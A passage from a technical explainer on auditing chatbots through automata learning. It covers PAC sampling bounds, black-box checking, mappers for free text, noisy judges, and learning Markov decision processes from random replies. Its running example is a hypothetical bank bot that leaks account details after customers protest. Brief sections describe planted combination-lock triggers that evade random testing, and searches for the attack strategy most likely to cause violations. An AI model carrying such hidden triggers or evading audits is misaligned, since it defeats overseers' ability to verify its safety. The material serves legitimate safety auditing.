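Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, offers a substitute that needs no bound on the number of states. The auditor declares a usage distribution, draws conversations from it independently, and compares the bot's replies with those the hypothesis predicts. Any mismatch is a counterexample. If there is none, the learner accepts the hypothesis. The number of conversations that replaces the *i*-th equivalence query, counting from 0, is

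*qᵢ* = (1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + (*i* + 1) ln 2), rounded up.

Here ε is the largest share of wrongly predicted conversations that the auditor will tolerate, and δ is the largest acceptable chance that the whole procedure ends with a model whose error exceeds ε. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first equivalence query takes 369 conversations, the second 439 and the third 508.

To derive the formula, suppose a hypothesis is wrong about more than a share ε of conversations. A single draw misses the error with probability at most 1 − ε, and *q* independent draws all miss it with probability at most (1 − ε)^*q*, which is less than *e*^(−ε*q*). Using *qᵢ* draws reduces this probability to at most δ/2^(*i*+1). Over all equivalence queries, these probabilities add up to at most δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + … = δ. The number of draws has to grow with each query because each new hypothesis is another opportunity to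 accept a bad model by luck.

The number of conversations needed grows modestly with the number of states. A system with 20 states needs at most 20 equivalence queries, which together take about 20,600 conversations, regardless of the number of inputs. By comparison, a single W-method suite for 20 states could need 4 million tests.

Readers of a certificate should check what δ means in it. *PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis* (2015) uses δ for the confidence, so 95% confidence is δ = 0.95, and its sample-size formula contains 1/(1 − δ). Entering δ = 0.05 in that formula would give only 75 conversations for the first query and 5% confidence in the result.

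Researchers call this kind of guarantee "probably approximately correct", or PAC. *Probably* refers to δ and *approximately* to ε. With the values above, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the final model predicts the bot's replies correctly in at least 99% of conversations from the declared distribution. If the model also satisfies the safety rule, every real violation must be a conversation that the model gets wrong, so violations make up at most 1% as well. (Whether an auditor needs a model to bound that risk is a separate question.)

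In the bank bot example, the chance of finding the error depends heavily on the distribution of conversations. Among three-message conversations, the two-state hypothesis is wrong only about *ppa*. If the three inputs are equally likely, the chance that 369 draws all miss *ppa* is less than one in a million. With the customers described earlier, who protest only 10% of the time, *ppa* makes up 0.5% of conversations, and 369 draws miss it about 16% of the time. The hypothesis would still meet the 1% tolerance, so the certificate would be true, but the bot would disclose account details to about 5,000 unverified customers in a million such conversations.

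### The combination lock

Moore's 1956 paper describes an extreme case of this weakness, a machine that works like a combination lock. Its states form a row, and in each state only one input moves the machine forward. Any other input sends it back to the start. Nothing visible happens until it reaches the last state. With *d* inputs and *n* states, a tester may have to try all *d*^(*n*−1) combinations.

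The bot from the previous section with a secret opening series of 20 requests and protests is a lock of this kind. Suppose each conversation in the usage distribution has 20 messages, each equally likely to be a request or a protest, followed by a final request. The secret series then has a probability of 1 in 2²⁰, about one in a million, and the chance that 369 draws include it is roughly 0.035%. The two-state hypothesis meets the 1% tolerance because it is wrong on only about one conversation in a million. But someone who has read the series on an internet forum will get the account details every time.

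Choosing a much smaller ε doesn't solve the problem. At a tolerance of one in 2²⁰, the auditor would need about 3.9 million draws for the first equivalence query, which is more than the 1.05 million series that exist, because random draws repeat. The W-method does no better if the tester doesn't know that only requests and protests matter. The first suite with middle parts long enough to include the series is the one with 5.8 billion conversations.

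An accidental fault is unlikely to be this specific, but a deliberately planted trigger could be. An auditor can't rule out such a trigger without information from outside the tests, such as access to the bot's code, however small the measured error is.

### Checking the rule on every hypothesis

A safety auditor doesn't necessarily need a complete model, because even an incomplete hypothesis may suggest how the bot can break a rule. Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis proposed using every hypothesis this way in *Black Box Checking* (1999).

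Each time the learner produces a hypothesis, a model checker combines it with the safety monitor and searches the reachable pairs of states for a violation. This requires no conversations with the real system, because the checker uses only the model. If it finds an input sequence that breaks the rule, the auditor sends that sequence to the real system. If the system breaks the rule as predicted, the auditor has found a fault. Otherwise, the hypothesis was wrong, and the learner uses the sequence as a counterexample. The search for other differences between the model and the system, which takes many conversations, begins only once a hypothesis satisfies the rule.

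The bank bot's two-state hypothesis satisfies the rule "no disclosure before *v*", so the checker finds no counterexample to replay on the bot, and the auditor still needs a test like *ppa*. Suppose a second rule limits the bot to disclosing account details three times in one conversation. In the hypothesis, a verified customer gets an answer to every request, so *vaaaa* breaks this rule. The learner had never sent more than three messages in a row. The auditor now sends these five, and the bot discloses four times, which exposes a fault in a single conversation. If the bot had refused the fourth request, the learner would have discovered that the bot counts disclosures and that the model lacks several states.

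The checker can also replace a rule that the hypothesis already satisfies with a stricter one, as Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga (2021) do in *Efficient Black-Box Checking via Model Checking with Strengthened Specifications*. The hypothesis is more likely to break the stricter rule, which gives the auditor another sequence to replay and often another correction to the model. On a simulated automatic car transmission, this made the search up to 66% faster.

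### How quickly it finds faults

Most users of automata learning have nevertheless checked their rules only once, on the final model. Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) measured the drawbacks of this practice in *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*. A revised version, *Quick Bug Detection Through Black-Box Checking* (2026), has the latest figures. They used 77 models that others had learned from Bluetooth chips, implementations of the security protocols SSH and DTLS, and industrial controllers made by ASML. Together these models break their safety rules in 310 known ways. The researchers simulated each system from its model and repeated every experiment with 50 random seeds.

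Ordinary learning recovered the full model for 32 systems, which account for 118 of the violations. For these, black-box checking needed on average 3% of the queries that learning the full model took (3.4% in the 2025 version). If anything, this comparison favors full learning, because the researchers knew the true models and could stop as soon as the hypothesis was right, whereas an auditor would have to keep testing.

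Black-box checking also worked on systems too large to learn completely. One ASML controller has 3,966 states, but hypotheses with about 14 states were enough to show that it breaks 5 of its 17 rules. Across the benchmark, the systems had 210 states on average, and the hypotheses that exposed the faults had about 17. Evidently, many faults can be found without a detailed model of the rest of the system.

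The ASML controllers come from the 2019 edition of RERS, a competition for software-checking methods, and are the most difficult part of the benchmark. The revised evaluation reports that black-box checking found 96% of their violations. An auditor should expect less from a single run. The evaluation reports that an average run found 278 of all 310 violations and that all the misses were in the RERS systems, which works out at about 83% of the 182 RERS violations. All 50 runs together found 304 of the 310, so repeating the search with different seeds can find violations that a single run misses.

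Monitoring every conversation during learning and testing, not only the replayed ones, cut the number of queries by another 21% on average. An auditor needs almost nothing extra to do this, since the safety monitor already exists.

The researchers also compared black-box checking with tests derived from the safety rules alone. Rule-based testing found 32 of 48 violations, although it could run ten tests for every query that black-box checking had needed. Black-box checking found all 48 in every run. The comparison favoured black-box checking, because the researchers had picked violations that it could find with low to moderate effort. Their explanation would still apply to chatbots. A rule includes only a few relevant inputs, and reaching the fault may require others. The bank's rule is about requests and identity checks, so a tester guided by the rule alone has no reason to try two protests,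 whereas a learner tries protests because they are on its list of inputs.

All the benchmark systems are deterministic, and none is a chatbot. The RERS controllers also follow artificial rules, which the competition's organisers generated automatically. The figures are good evidence that checking every hypothesis is better than checking only the final one, but they do not predict how many of a chatbot's faults an auditor would find.

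### Finding a violation and finding none

Once the auditor has replayed a violation on the system, the finding does not depend on assumptions about the number of states or the usage distribution, or on the rest of the model being correct. If the bot discloses account details after *ppa*, the transcript proves that this version breaks the rule, and anyone with access to that version can repeat the conversation. The mapper might have misclassified the reply, but a person can check that by reading a few lines.

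This kind of proof works only for safety rules in the strict sense, meaning rules that a finite conversation can break. "The bot must eventually offer a human adviser" is not such a rule, because after any number of messages the offer might still come. The original version of black-box checking also covered rules like this, but it needed a known bound on the number of states, so the recent evaluation left them out.

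When the search ends without a violation, the original method reports that the system satisfies the rule. Shijubo and colleagues more carefully write that the procedure "deems" the system and the model equivalent. The strength of that verdict depends on the tests that the last hypothesis passed. For a repaired bank bot, passing the W-method's 135 conversations would rule out any violation, provided the bot is deterministic and has at most five states. If the search had instead ended because the first hypothesis passed 369 random conversations, the auditor could say with at least 95% confidence that violations make up no more than 1% of the declared usage. The searches in the evaluation used randomly generated tests with no such stopping rule, and on the largest systems they ended when a budget ran out. An auditor who stops because the budget ran out can report how extensive the search was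 and that it found no violation, but cannot claim that none exists.

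## How is free conversation turned into a finite set of inputs and outputs?

The 135 conversations that would certify the repaired bank bot are sequences of the letters *a*, *v* and *p*. The bot itself reads and writes sentences, and there are far too many possible sentences for a state table. A component called the mapper translates between letters and sentences. Many teams had built one for their own experiments before Fides Aarts, Bengt Jonsson and Johan Uijen formally defined it in 2010.

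### The two halves of a mapper

A mapper has an input half, which writes the messages, and an output half, which sorts the replies. Aichernig, Bloem and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Behavior Model of Hybrid Systems Through Combining Model-Based Testing*, built a simple mapper for two simulated trucks driving in convoy. The learner had six inputs, such as "fast-acc" and "hard-brake". For "fast-acc", the mapper made the leading truck accelerate at 1.5 m/s² for half a second. It sorted the distance between the trucks into one of seven ranges, with the shortest labeled "crash". After a crash, it reported "crash" for every further input until the next reset, so the learner did not have to model what happens after a violation.

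Some mappers also need a memory. Aarts, Heidarian and colleagues (2012), in *Automata Learning Through Counterexample Guided Abstraction Refinement*, give the example of a system where users register a name and password and then log in with them. The correct login message depends on what the user registered earlier, so the mapper stores the registered pair. It then needs only four abstract inputs: register, correct login, wrong login and log out. If the learner sends "correct login" before anyone has registered, no such message exists, and the mapper returns "undefined" without contacting the system. The bank's *v* would also need a memory if the identity check used a one-time code.

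A mapper has a set of memory states and a function that assigns one abstract symbol to every message and every reply, given the current memory state. This function is easy to write down for passwords and distances, but for a chatbot the auditor has to decide which sentences count as a protest and which replies count as a refusal. The input half of the function is often a list of wordings, and the output half is a set of keyword rules or a second language model that classifies the replies.

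### Two ways to protest

Suppose the mapper has two wordings for *p*, "This is outrageous!" and "I'm a little disappointed." Suppose also that the original, faulty bot is still deterministic but loosens only for an outraged customer. It apologises to a disappointed one and stays in the same state.

If the mapper picks a wording at random each time, *ppa* stands for four conversations, and the bot discloses account details in only one of them. The learner gets a disclosure in about a quarter of its attempts and a refusal in the rest, even though the bot is deterministic. L* cannot record this because each entry in its table holds a single answer. Aarts and colleagues report that LearnLib crashed when a mapper produced such contradictions.

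Always using the same wording removes the contradiction, but it can also hide the fault. If the mapper only sends "I'm a little disappointed", protests never change the bot's state, so the two-state hypothesis correctly predicts the bot's response to everything the mapper can send, and all 135 conversations pass. The auditor would then certify a bot that discloses account details to anyone who expresses outrage twice.

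The auditor could instead make every wording a separate input, but the number of tests grows quickly. With two kinds of protest there are four inputs, and the suite that allows for five states grows from 135 conversations to 448. Using ten wordings for each of the original three inputs gives 30 inputs and a suite of about 1.6 million conversations, which would take 16 months at 135 an hour. The learner's queries grow only in proportion to the number of inputs, but they can still become a burden. Aarts and colleagues found that LearnLib's performance degraded severely above 20 inputs, and a mapper that distinguished everything that might matter in their login procedure would need more than 160 inputs.

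Ordinary software can also behave nondeterministically. *Learning MQTT with Mapper*, a page in a collection of benchmark models, covers experiments with five MQTT brokers, which are servers that pass messages between devices. Researchers tried seven mappers on each broker, and 3 of the 35 attempts failed because of nondeterminism.

### Splitting an input when replies conflict

Aarts and colleagues' tool, Tomte, starts with the coarsest possible mapper and refines it only when necessary. It learns systems that handle data values such as names, passwords and session numbers. While the learner builds its hypothesis, the mapper sends a fresh value every time. During testing, it also repeats earlier values. If a reply then differs from the prediction, either the hypothesis is wrong or the mapper is treating two different inputs as one.

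To find out whether the repetition of values matters, Tomte reruns the test with fresh values in place of the repeated ones. If the outcome stays the same, the repetition was irrelevant, and the learner receives an ordinary counterexample. If the outcome changes, Tomte replaces the values one at a time until it finds two whose equality affects the outcome. It then adds that distinction to the alphabet and restarts the learner. For the login procedure, two refinements were enough, producing an alphabet of 7 inputs, compared with 4 in the best handmade mapper.

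An auditor can treat wordings in much the same way. When *ppa* leads to a disclosure in one conversation and a refusal in another, the auditor resends the exact sentences from both. If each conversation ends the same way again, the wording is probably the cause, and changing one sentence at a time will show which wording matters. The auditor then splits the input *p* into "outraged protest" and "mild protest". If identical sentences get different replies, changing the alphabet will not help, and the cause must be random sampling or some state that the reset did not clear.

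Aarts and colleagues prove that their refinement always ends, but the proof does not carry over to chatbots. It applies to systems that can only check whether values are equal and remember only the first and last value of each parameter, so there are finitely many distinctions to add. Sentences differ in tone, length, language, spelling and much else, so an alphabet that accounts for every conflict found so far can still fail on the next wording.

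Language models can propose the alphabet, which saves a lot of work. The tools AgentEval and ATLAS, described later, use language models to make labels. But a label that reads well, such as "customer complains", may cover two wordings that affect the bot differently, so the auditor has to test a proposed alphabet for conflicts like any other.

### Leaving the conflict in the model

Pferscher and Aichernig (2020), in *Learning Abstracted Non-deterministic Finite State Machines*, accept the conflicts that a coarse alphabet causes and learn a model that allows several replies to the same input in the same state. The state, the input and the reply must together determine the next state, as Pferscher (2023) explains in *Automata Learning for Security Testing and Analysis in Networked Environments*.

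For the bank bot with random wordings, such a model would reach, after two protests, a state where a request can lead to either a refusal or a disclosure. The auditor would learn that a disclosure is possible, but not which wording causes it. This is often enough to start an investigation. But the learner has to repeat each sequence until every possible reply has appeared, and no number of repetitions can confirm that it has. If a disclosure follows one time in four, ten attempts still miss it about 6% of the time.

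Pferscher and Aichernig also merge similar states to keep the models small. They used the method to learn models of five MQTT brokers that each served several clients at once. A safety auditor would need to be careful with merging, because two states can be alike in everything except what the safety rule covers.

Some conflicts come from noise, which an auditor would not want in the model. The usual remedy is to repeat each query and take the majority answer. This takes enough repeats to keep wrong answers out of the model, but not so many that the run becomes impractical. *Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning* (Ferreira, Henry and colleagues, 2023) describes a framework that lets some wrong answers through and corrects them later. The framework stores all observations in a tree outside the learner. When a new observation contradicts an old one, the framework corrects the tree and restarts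 the learner. The restarted learner gets its answers from the tree, so it needs no new tests for anything the tree still contains.

In simulations based on 36 models of real systems, 95.5% of runs with this framework produced the correct model, compared with 79.5% of runs that used only repeats and majority votes. The simulated noise affected each symbol at random, so a wrong answer was unlikely to recur in the same place. A mapper's misreadings are often less random, which makes them more likely to recur.

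### What the guarantee covers

Aarts and colleagues also prove a result about translating an abstract model's symbols back into actual messages and replies. If the abstract model allows everything the system does as seen through the mapper, the translated model allows everything the real system does. It may also allow more, because "refuse" stands for many different sentences and the model doesn't specify which one the bot will use. The translated model can still be used to check a safety rule, because if it allows no behavior that breaks the rule, the bot never breaks it.

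The theorem assumes that the model is right for every message in each class, including wordings that nobody has tried, but tests can send only some of those messages. Tomte's mapper chooses messages at random when it tests a hypothesis, and Aarts and colleagues leave open whether this is a good method. If an auditor has ten wordings for "protest", the tests provide evidence about those ten, and extending the result to an eleventh is a guess, though perhaps a reasonable one.

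The guarantees in the previous section therefore apply only to the chatbot as seen through one mapper. They don't cover user messages that no abstract input generates, however complete the test suite. For example, the auditor's *v* always passes the identity check. Suppose the repaired bot has another fault and gives in after three failed checks. No sequence of *a*, *v* and *p* contains a failed check, so the auditor could allow for 21 states, run all 5.8 billion conversations and never find the fault. Adding a fourth input for a failed check would expose the fault quickly, but someone would first have to think of including that input.

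The same applies to messages in another language, uploaded pictures and pasted documents. A certificate should therefore list the abstract inputs and include either their wordings or the program that generates those wordings.

### When the judge is wrong

Errors in labelling the chatbot's replies can distort the results even when the inputs are well chosen. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 replies, or 0.1%, are unsafe. A judge catches all ten but also flags 1% of the safe replies, which adds about 100 false alarms. Only about one in eleven flagged replies is then unsafe. An auditor who reported the flagged share as the rate of unsafe replies would report 1.1%, eleven times the true rate.

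If the judge's error rates are known, there is a simple correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Let *Se* be the sensitivity, the share of unsafe replies that the judge flags, and *Sp* the specificity, the share of safe replies that it leaves alone. If the true share of unsafe replies is π, the judge will on average flag a share

*f* = π × *Se* + (1 − π) × (1 − *Sp*).

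Solving for π gives

π = (*f* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

In the example, this is (0.011 + 0.99 − 1) / (1 + 0.99 − 1), or about 0.1%, which is correct.

When violations are rare, however, the correction is very sensitive to the specificity. If the auditor enters 99% but the judge's specificity is really 98.9%, the estimate doubles to 0.2%. If it is really 99.1%, the estimate falls just below zero. Measuring the specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point takes about 38,000 replies that people have confirmed to be safe, almost four times as many as the audit contains. Even if the auditor knows the exact specificity, chance can easily make the number of false alarms 20 higher or lower than expected, which is twice the number of real cases.

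The formula also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in the audit as in the sample used to measure them. They may differ, because the learner steers the bot into unusual states, where replies may be harder to classify.

With numbers like these, it would be better to have a person read the 110 flagged replies. This takes perhaps an afternoon and removes the false alarms, but it does not find unsafe replies that the judge missed. At 80% sensitivity, the judge would miss two of the ten unsafe replies, which would be among the roughly 9,900 that nobody has read. Reading 500 of those at random would have only a 10% chance of finding at least one.

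One wrong label can change the learned model, so automata learning tolerates labeling errors less well than statistical estimation does. The run that learned the bank bot used 90 messages. If the mapper misread each reply independently with a probability of 1%, the chance of at least one wrong label would be about 60%. If it mistook the refusal at the end of *aa* for a disclosure, the row for *a* in the first table would look like the row for *v*, and the hypothesis would imply that a single request unlocks the bot. This error does little harm, because anyone who reads the transcript will notice it. But if the mapper mistook the disclosure at the end of *ppa* for a refusal, the counterexample would disappear, and nobody would have a reason to read that transcript.

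### Errors that recur on the same text

Repetition works well against independent errors. If a judge is right 90% of the time on some reply, the majority of three votes is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if the reply contains a partly masked account number, and the judge recognises it as a disclosure only 40% of the time, more votes make the result more consistent but also more likely to be wrong. A single vote is wrong 60% of the time, and the majority of 101 votes is wrong about 98% of the time.

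Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2026), in *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query*, call this a persistent error. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 OpenAI model, whether various binary numbers were divisible by three, repeating each question 30 times. For several numbers, most answers were wrong. Newer models would presumably do better on this task, but the problem can arise with any classifier. A keyword rule is an extreme case because it makes the same mistake every time. Ferreira and colleagues' framework can't correct such a mistake either, since the observations never contradict one another.

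Chen and colleagues' algorithm, CAPAL, learns despite persistent errors. It compares labels across many different texts, where errors are more likely to be independent, rather than querying the same text again. To decide whether two histories lead to the same state, it adds the same continuations to both and counts how often the labels differ. If the histories lead to the same state, the labels differ only when exactly one of them is wrong. With an error rate of η, this happens with probability 2η(1 − η), which is 18% for η = 10%. CAPAL separates the histories only if the labels differ more often than this by a set margin, which is at most √(ln(2/α) / (2*m*)). Here *m* is the number of continuations, and α limits the chance of separating two histories that lead to the same state. With 100 continuations and α = 5%, the threshold is at most 32%.

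States that rarely behave differently are hard to distinguish in this way. Of the 12 continuations of one or two messages, only *pa* leads to different final replies from the bank bot's "locked" and "loosened" states. That is 8% of the continuations, while a classifier with a 5% error rate would make two identical states disagree 9.5% of the time. CAPAL would probably merge "locked" and "loosened" until a counterexample separated them.

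Chen and colleagues tested the algorithm on small machines that accept or reject words. GPT-4o read a plain-English description of each machine and labelled the words. The table gives the share of machines that each algorithm learned exactly. LearnAnyway is an older method by Angluin and others for learning from a teacher who makes mistakes.

| How the language model produced labels | Wrong labels | L* | LearnAnyway | CAPAL |
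|---|---|---|---|---|
| direct answer | 15.6% | 7% | 11% | 25% |
| step-by-step reasoning | 6.8% | 39% | 50% | 57% |
| reasoning, then a second check | 4.4% | 43% | 71% | 68% |
| reasoning with similar examples | 4.7% | 54% | 71% | 82% |
| program written once, then reused | 1.3% | 68% | 79% | 93% |

CAPAL did best in four of the five settings, but better labels helped more than a better algorithm. L* learned more machines with labels from a program than CAPAL did with labels from direct answers or step-by-step reasoning. An auditor might therefore ask a language model to write a checking program instead of asking it to judge each reply. This suits a rule about account numbers better than a rule about manipulation, because no short program can decide whether a reply is manipulative.

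CAPAL's guarantee allows for wrong labels, but it requires an equivalence oracle that gives valid counterexamples and never misses a wrong hypothesis, which a chatbot audit can't easily provide. CAPAL uses the correct label that comes with each counterexample to override its earlier labels. When Chen and colleagues tried an oracle that missed existing counterexamples up to 10% of the time, CAPAL typically still learned 80% to 95% of the machines. Querying the oracle four times brought the figure back to nearly 100%.

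Those misses were independent, so four attempts reduced a 10% chance of a miss to 0.01%. In an audit, a fixed test suite that doesn't contain *ppa* will miss the bank's fault however often the auditor runs it. Even a suite that does contain *ppa* may not help, because the same judge labels the reply and may again mistake a masked account number for a refusal. The auditor needs a source of labels that doesn't share the judge's mistakes. For the bank bot, a short program can search every reply for the last four digits of the account number, which the auditor knows from opening the test account.

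## Which guarantees survive when the replies are random?

A program that searches for the account number gives correct labels, but it can't make the bot give the same reply every time. Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same messages after the same reset can lead to a refusal in one session and a disclosure in the next. Suppose the bank's fault is now random, so that after two protests without an identity check, the bot discloses account details in response to 2% of requests and refuses the rest. Neither reply changes its state. L* would most likely send *ppa*, get a refusal, and record it as the only possible reply. The 135 conversations meant to certify a repaired bot contain 18 requests that could trigger the fault, and there is about a 70% chance that none of them would.

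### Waiting until every reply has appeared

When a system's replies vary, testers traditionally repeat each test. They rely on the complete testing assumption, that some known number of repetitions is enough to show every reply the system can give to an input sequence. Each entry in the learner's table becomes a set of possible replies, and two histories differ if their sets differ. Much of the theory for deterministic systems then still applies. Kocsis and colleagues, for example, extend the W-method to nondeterministic automata and to weighted ones, whose transitions have numbers attached. Their test suites specify which sequences to send, but an auditor still has to decide how often to repeat each one.

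For a chatbot, the set of possible replies is almost useless. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary (a word or part of a word) a score *z*, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token *i* = *e*^(*zᵢ*) / Σ*ⱼ* *e*^(*zⱼ*).

An exponential is never zero, so every token has some chance of appearing, and so does every text up to the length limit. Even a bot with no access to the account could produce the right eight-digit account number by luck, about once in 100 million random guesses. Many deployments truncate the distribution by dropping the least likely tokens before sampling. This makes some texts impossible, but an outside auditor usually can't see the truncation setting. A fixed filter outside the model can also rule out a disclosure.

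If every kind of reply is possible after every history, the sets of possible replies are all the same and can't distinguish one history from another. A learner that recorded only these sets, and somehow repeated its queries often enough to complete them, would infer a single state in which any kind of reply can occur. Both a good bot and a bad one could disclose account details, so the auditor has to ask how often each does so.

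### Comparing histories by frequency

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a state model that includes these frequencies. The tester chooses the input, but the output and next state are random. Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues (2019), in *L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)*, adapted L* to MDPs and called the result L*_MDP.

Like Pferscher and Aichernig's method, their algorithm assumes that the state, the input and the reply together determine the next state. The reply may be random, but someone who knew the model and had read the conversation could always name the current state. The assumption fails if part of a chatbot's state never shows in its replies. In *Active Learning of Markov Decision Processes using Baum-Welch algorithm (Extended)*, Bacci, Ingólfsdóttir and colleagues (2021) note that IoAlergia, the main competing method, also needs this assumption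 to converge to the true model.

A history now has to include the replies as well as the messages, because a reply can affect which state comes next. L*_MDP replaces the output query with an output distribution query, which returns the probability of each reply after a given history and one more message. The Myhill-Nerode relation now uses the function *M* that gives these distributions. Two histories *u* and *w* are equivalent if they end in the same reply and *M*(*uz*) = *M*(*wz*) for every continuation *z*. The last replies must match because Tappler and colleagues attach each reply to the state it leads to. If there are finitely many equivalence classes, the smallest matching MDP, called the canonical MDP, has one state for each class of histories that can occur.

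*v* and *pp* led to the same behaviour in the deterministic bank bot, but in the random one a request leads to disclosure every time after *v* and only 2% of the time after *pp*.

If a teacher could supply exact probabilities, learning would work much as before. The table would hold distributions instead of single replies, each counterexample would add at least one state, and the learner would finish with the canonical MDP. Tappler and colleagues prove this. An auditor has no such teacher, however, and must estimate the probabilities from samples.

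### Learning from counts

In the sampling version of L*_MDP, a table entry might read "refuse 147, disclose 3". The learner uses an entry for comparisons only after a minimum number of observations, which the user sets. It treats two entries as different if a reply has appeared in one and never in the other, or if the share of some reply differs by more than

(√(1/*n*₁) + √(1/*n*₂)) × √(½ ln(2/α)).

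Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of observations, and a smaller α makes false alarms rarer. With 1,000 observations on each side and α = 0.05, the value used in the experiments, the shares must differ by more than 8.6 percentage points.

The check for missing replies can detect a rare fault much earlier than this, but it can also split one state into two. Suppose two histories both lead to the bank bot's 2% state and the learner has 100 observations of each. There is a 23% chance that a disclosure has appeared after only one of them, which would make the learner wrongly treat them as different states. Raising the minimum number of observations makes this error less likely for this reply, but a chatbot may have even rarer replies.

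Entries that pass both checks are "compatible", which means only that the data have not shown a difference. With 1,000 observations each, a history with a 16% disclosure rate is compatible with one at 10% and with one at 22%, but the 10% and 22% histories are not compatible with each other. The learner therefore chooses the history with the most observations to represent a state and assigns every history compatible with it to that state. It then repeats this with the remaining histories.

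If there is too little data to estimate a transition, that transition in the hypothesis leads to a special state labelled "chaos". An auditor can use this label to see which parts of the model still need testing.

The learner lists the sequences with too few observations and steers new conversations towards them. It can choose the messages but not the bot's replies, so it abandons an attempt when a reply differs from the one in the target sequence.

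It approximates the equivalence query with two kinds of test. First, it steers conversations toward randomly chosen states of the hypothesis, mixing in some random messages, and checks for a reply that the hypothesis rules out. Then it uses the same statistical test to compare all the conversations collected so far with the hypothesis and find transitions with the wrong probabilities.

More data would still improve the estimates even when the learner finds no counterexample, so finding none is not enough reason to stop. In most of the experiments, the learner ran for at least 500 rounds and stopped once "chaos" was unreachable and 99% of the table's rows matched exactly one state. It also stopped if it reached a maximum number of rounds. This rule is a heuristic and does not limit the error in the model.

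### How accurate the learned models were

Tappler and colleagues compared L*_MDP with IoAlergia, which infers an MDP from recorded runs. Both received about the same amount of data from four simulated systems whose true models the researchers knew. Two were grids on which a robot sometimes slips, one was a protocol in which two processes toss coins to reach agreement, and one was a slot machine. The distance in the table ranges from 0, for models that behave identically, to 1. Cells with several values list the true value first, if there is one, then the value for L*_MDP, then the value for IoAlergia.

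| System | Test runs by L*_MDP | States (true, learned) | Distance from true model | Highest probability of an event (true, learned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small grid | 391,530 | 35; 35, 21 | 0.14, 0.52 | goal within 11 steps: 96.2%; 96.5%, 23.1% |
| large grid | 515,950 | 72; 72, 31 | 0.11, 0.58 | goal within 14 steps: 93.5%; 94.0%, 2.1% |
| coin protocol | 98,064 | 272; 163, 94 | 0.11, 0.45 | ending in disagreement: 10.7%; 0%, 0% |
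| slot machine | 7,542,332 | 109; 109, 97 | 0.05, 0.25 | top prize: 36.4%; 37.2%, 39.9% |

L*_MDP produced a more accurate model than IoAlergia every time. IoAlergia did even worse when it learned from the runs that L*_MDP had selected, so better-chosen data does not seem to fully explain the difference.

The slot machine shows why the number of states is a poor sign of a model's quality. With a looser stopping rule, L*_MDP used about 1.6 million runs and also found 109 states, but the distance was 0.16 instead of 0.05. Tappler and colleagues suspect that some of the learned model's transitions led to the wrong states.

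For a safety auditor, the coin protocol is the most worrying case. An opponent who chooses the right inputs and has enough time can make the two processes finish in disagreement with a probability of up to 10.7%, but this probability is zero in both learned models. An auditor who relied on them would have certified that this failure could not happen. L*_MDP never reached many of the protocol's states because reaching them within a limited number of steps is very unlikely. Within 40 steps, even the best choice of inputs leads to disagreement only 0.17% of the time.

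### Convergence without a deadline

Tappler and colleagues prove that L*_MDP converges. As the number of samples grows without limit, with probability one the hypothesis eventually reaches and keeps the same structure as the canonical MDP, and its transition probabilities approach the true ones. The proof covers a simplified algorithm that chooses test inputs uniformly at random, makes α smaller as the data grow, omits the check for missing replies, and never stops. The algorithm used in the experiments had a fixed α, steered its tests, and stopped.

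Even for the simplified algorithm, the theorem doesn't establish when the model becomes correct, and an auditor can't tell from the run whether it already has. A PAC guarantee would bound the model's error when the learner stops. Tappler and colleagues leave such a guarantee to future work and expect that a distance measure suited to verification will be hard to find. Two models can agree closely on ordinary conversations even if only one contains a path to a violation.

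Part of Angluin's sampling argument survives. If 369 conversations drawn from the usage distribution contain no reply that the finished model rules out, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that such replies occur in at most 1% of conversations. But this does not show that the model gives the right probabilities for the replies it allows.

A stopping rule with a proven error bound exists for testers who can see the system's state. In *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) assume that the tester doesn't know the transition probabilities but sees which state the system reaches after each action. Their algorithm keeps a lower and an upper bound on the highest probability of reaching a target state, and it samples until the gap between them is small enough. The true value then lies between the bounds with a probability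 the user chooses in advance.

A certificate needs the upper bound. Brázdil and colleagues note that many other sampling methods choose actions at random or try several strategies, which gives only a lower bound on the worst case. If the target is a violation of the bank's rule, a lower bound can prove that the bot is dangerous but not that it is safe. However, a chat window does not show which state the bot is in. An auditor could take the states from a learned model instead, but the upper bound would then depend on that model being right.

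### Searching for the most dangerous strategy

Black-box checking, which tests the safety rule on every hypothesis, also has a version for random systems. Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga (2023), in *Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning*, combine L*_MDP with a probabilistic model checker. In a safety audit, the checker would search for the strategy most likely to cause a violation. A strategy is a rule for choosing each message based on the conversation so far, as a determined attacker would.

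The method then runs this strategy many times on the real system (5,000 times in most of the experiments) and compares the success rate with the model's prediction. If the two differ significantly, it searches the recorded runs for a short sequence whose frequency contradicts the model and gives that sequence to the learner. If it finds no difference, it looks for one using random inputs.

For the random bank bot, the best strategy is to protest twice and then keep asking. The probability of a disclosure is 18% within ten requests and 51% within 35. A certificate that gave only the 2% rate per request would make the bot look much safer than it is, so the certificate should also state how long a conversation may last.

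Shijubo and colleagues tested 24 properties on seven simulated systems, with 20 runs of the method for each. On average, the best strategy achieved more than 97.5% of the true maximum probability for every property. One system was an MQTT broker that could crash with 10% probability at each message. The true chance of a crash within 16 messages is 81.5%, and the strategies reached 80.8% on average and 78.8% in the worst run.

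Running the strategy on the real system was essential in some cases. On a larger slot machine, the true chance of winning the top prize within 13 moves was 49.9%. Testing the hypothesis only with random inputs instead produced strategies that won 0.5% of the time on average.

The experiments took between 1.2 million and 15 million messages. At three seconds per reply, that would be between six weeks and 17 months of continuous conversation with a chatbot. Running sessions in parallel would save time but would not reduce the cost of the messages.

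Once the auditor has fixed a strategy, its success rate is easy to bound. To estimate the rate to within ε with a confidence of 1 − δ, the auditor needs

*N* = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

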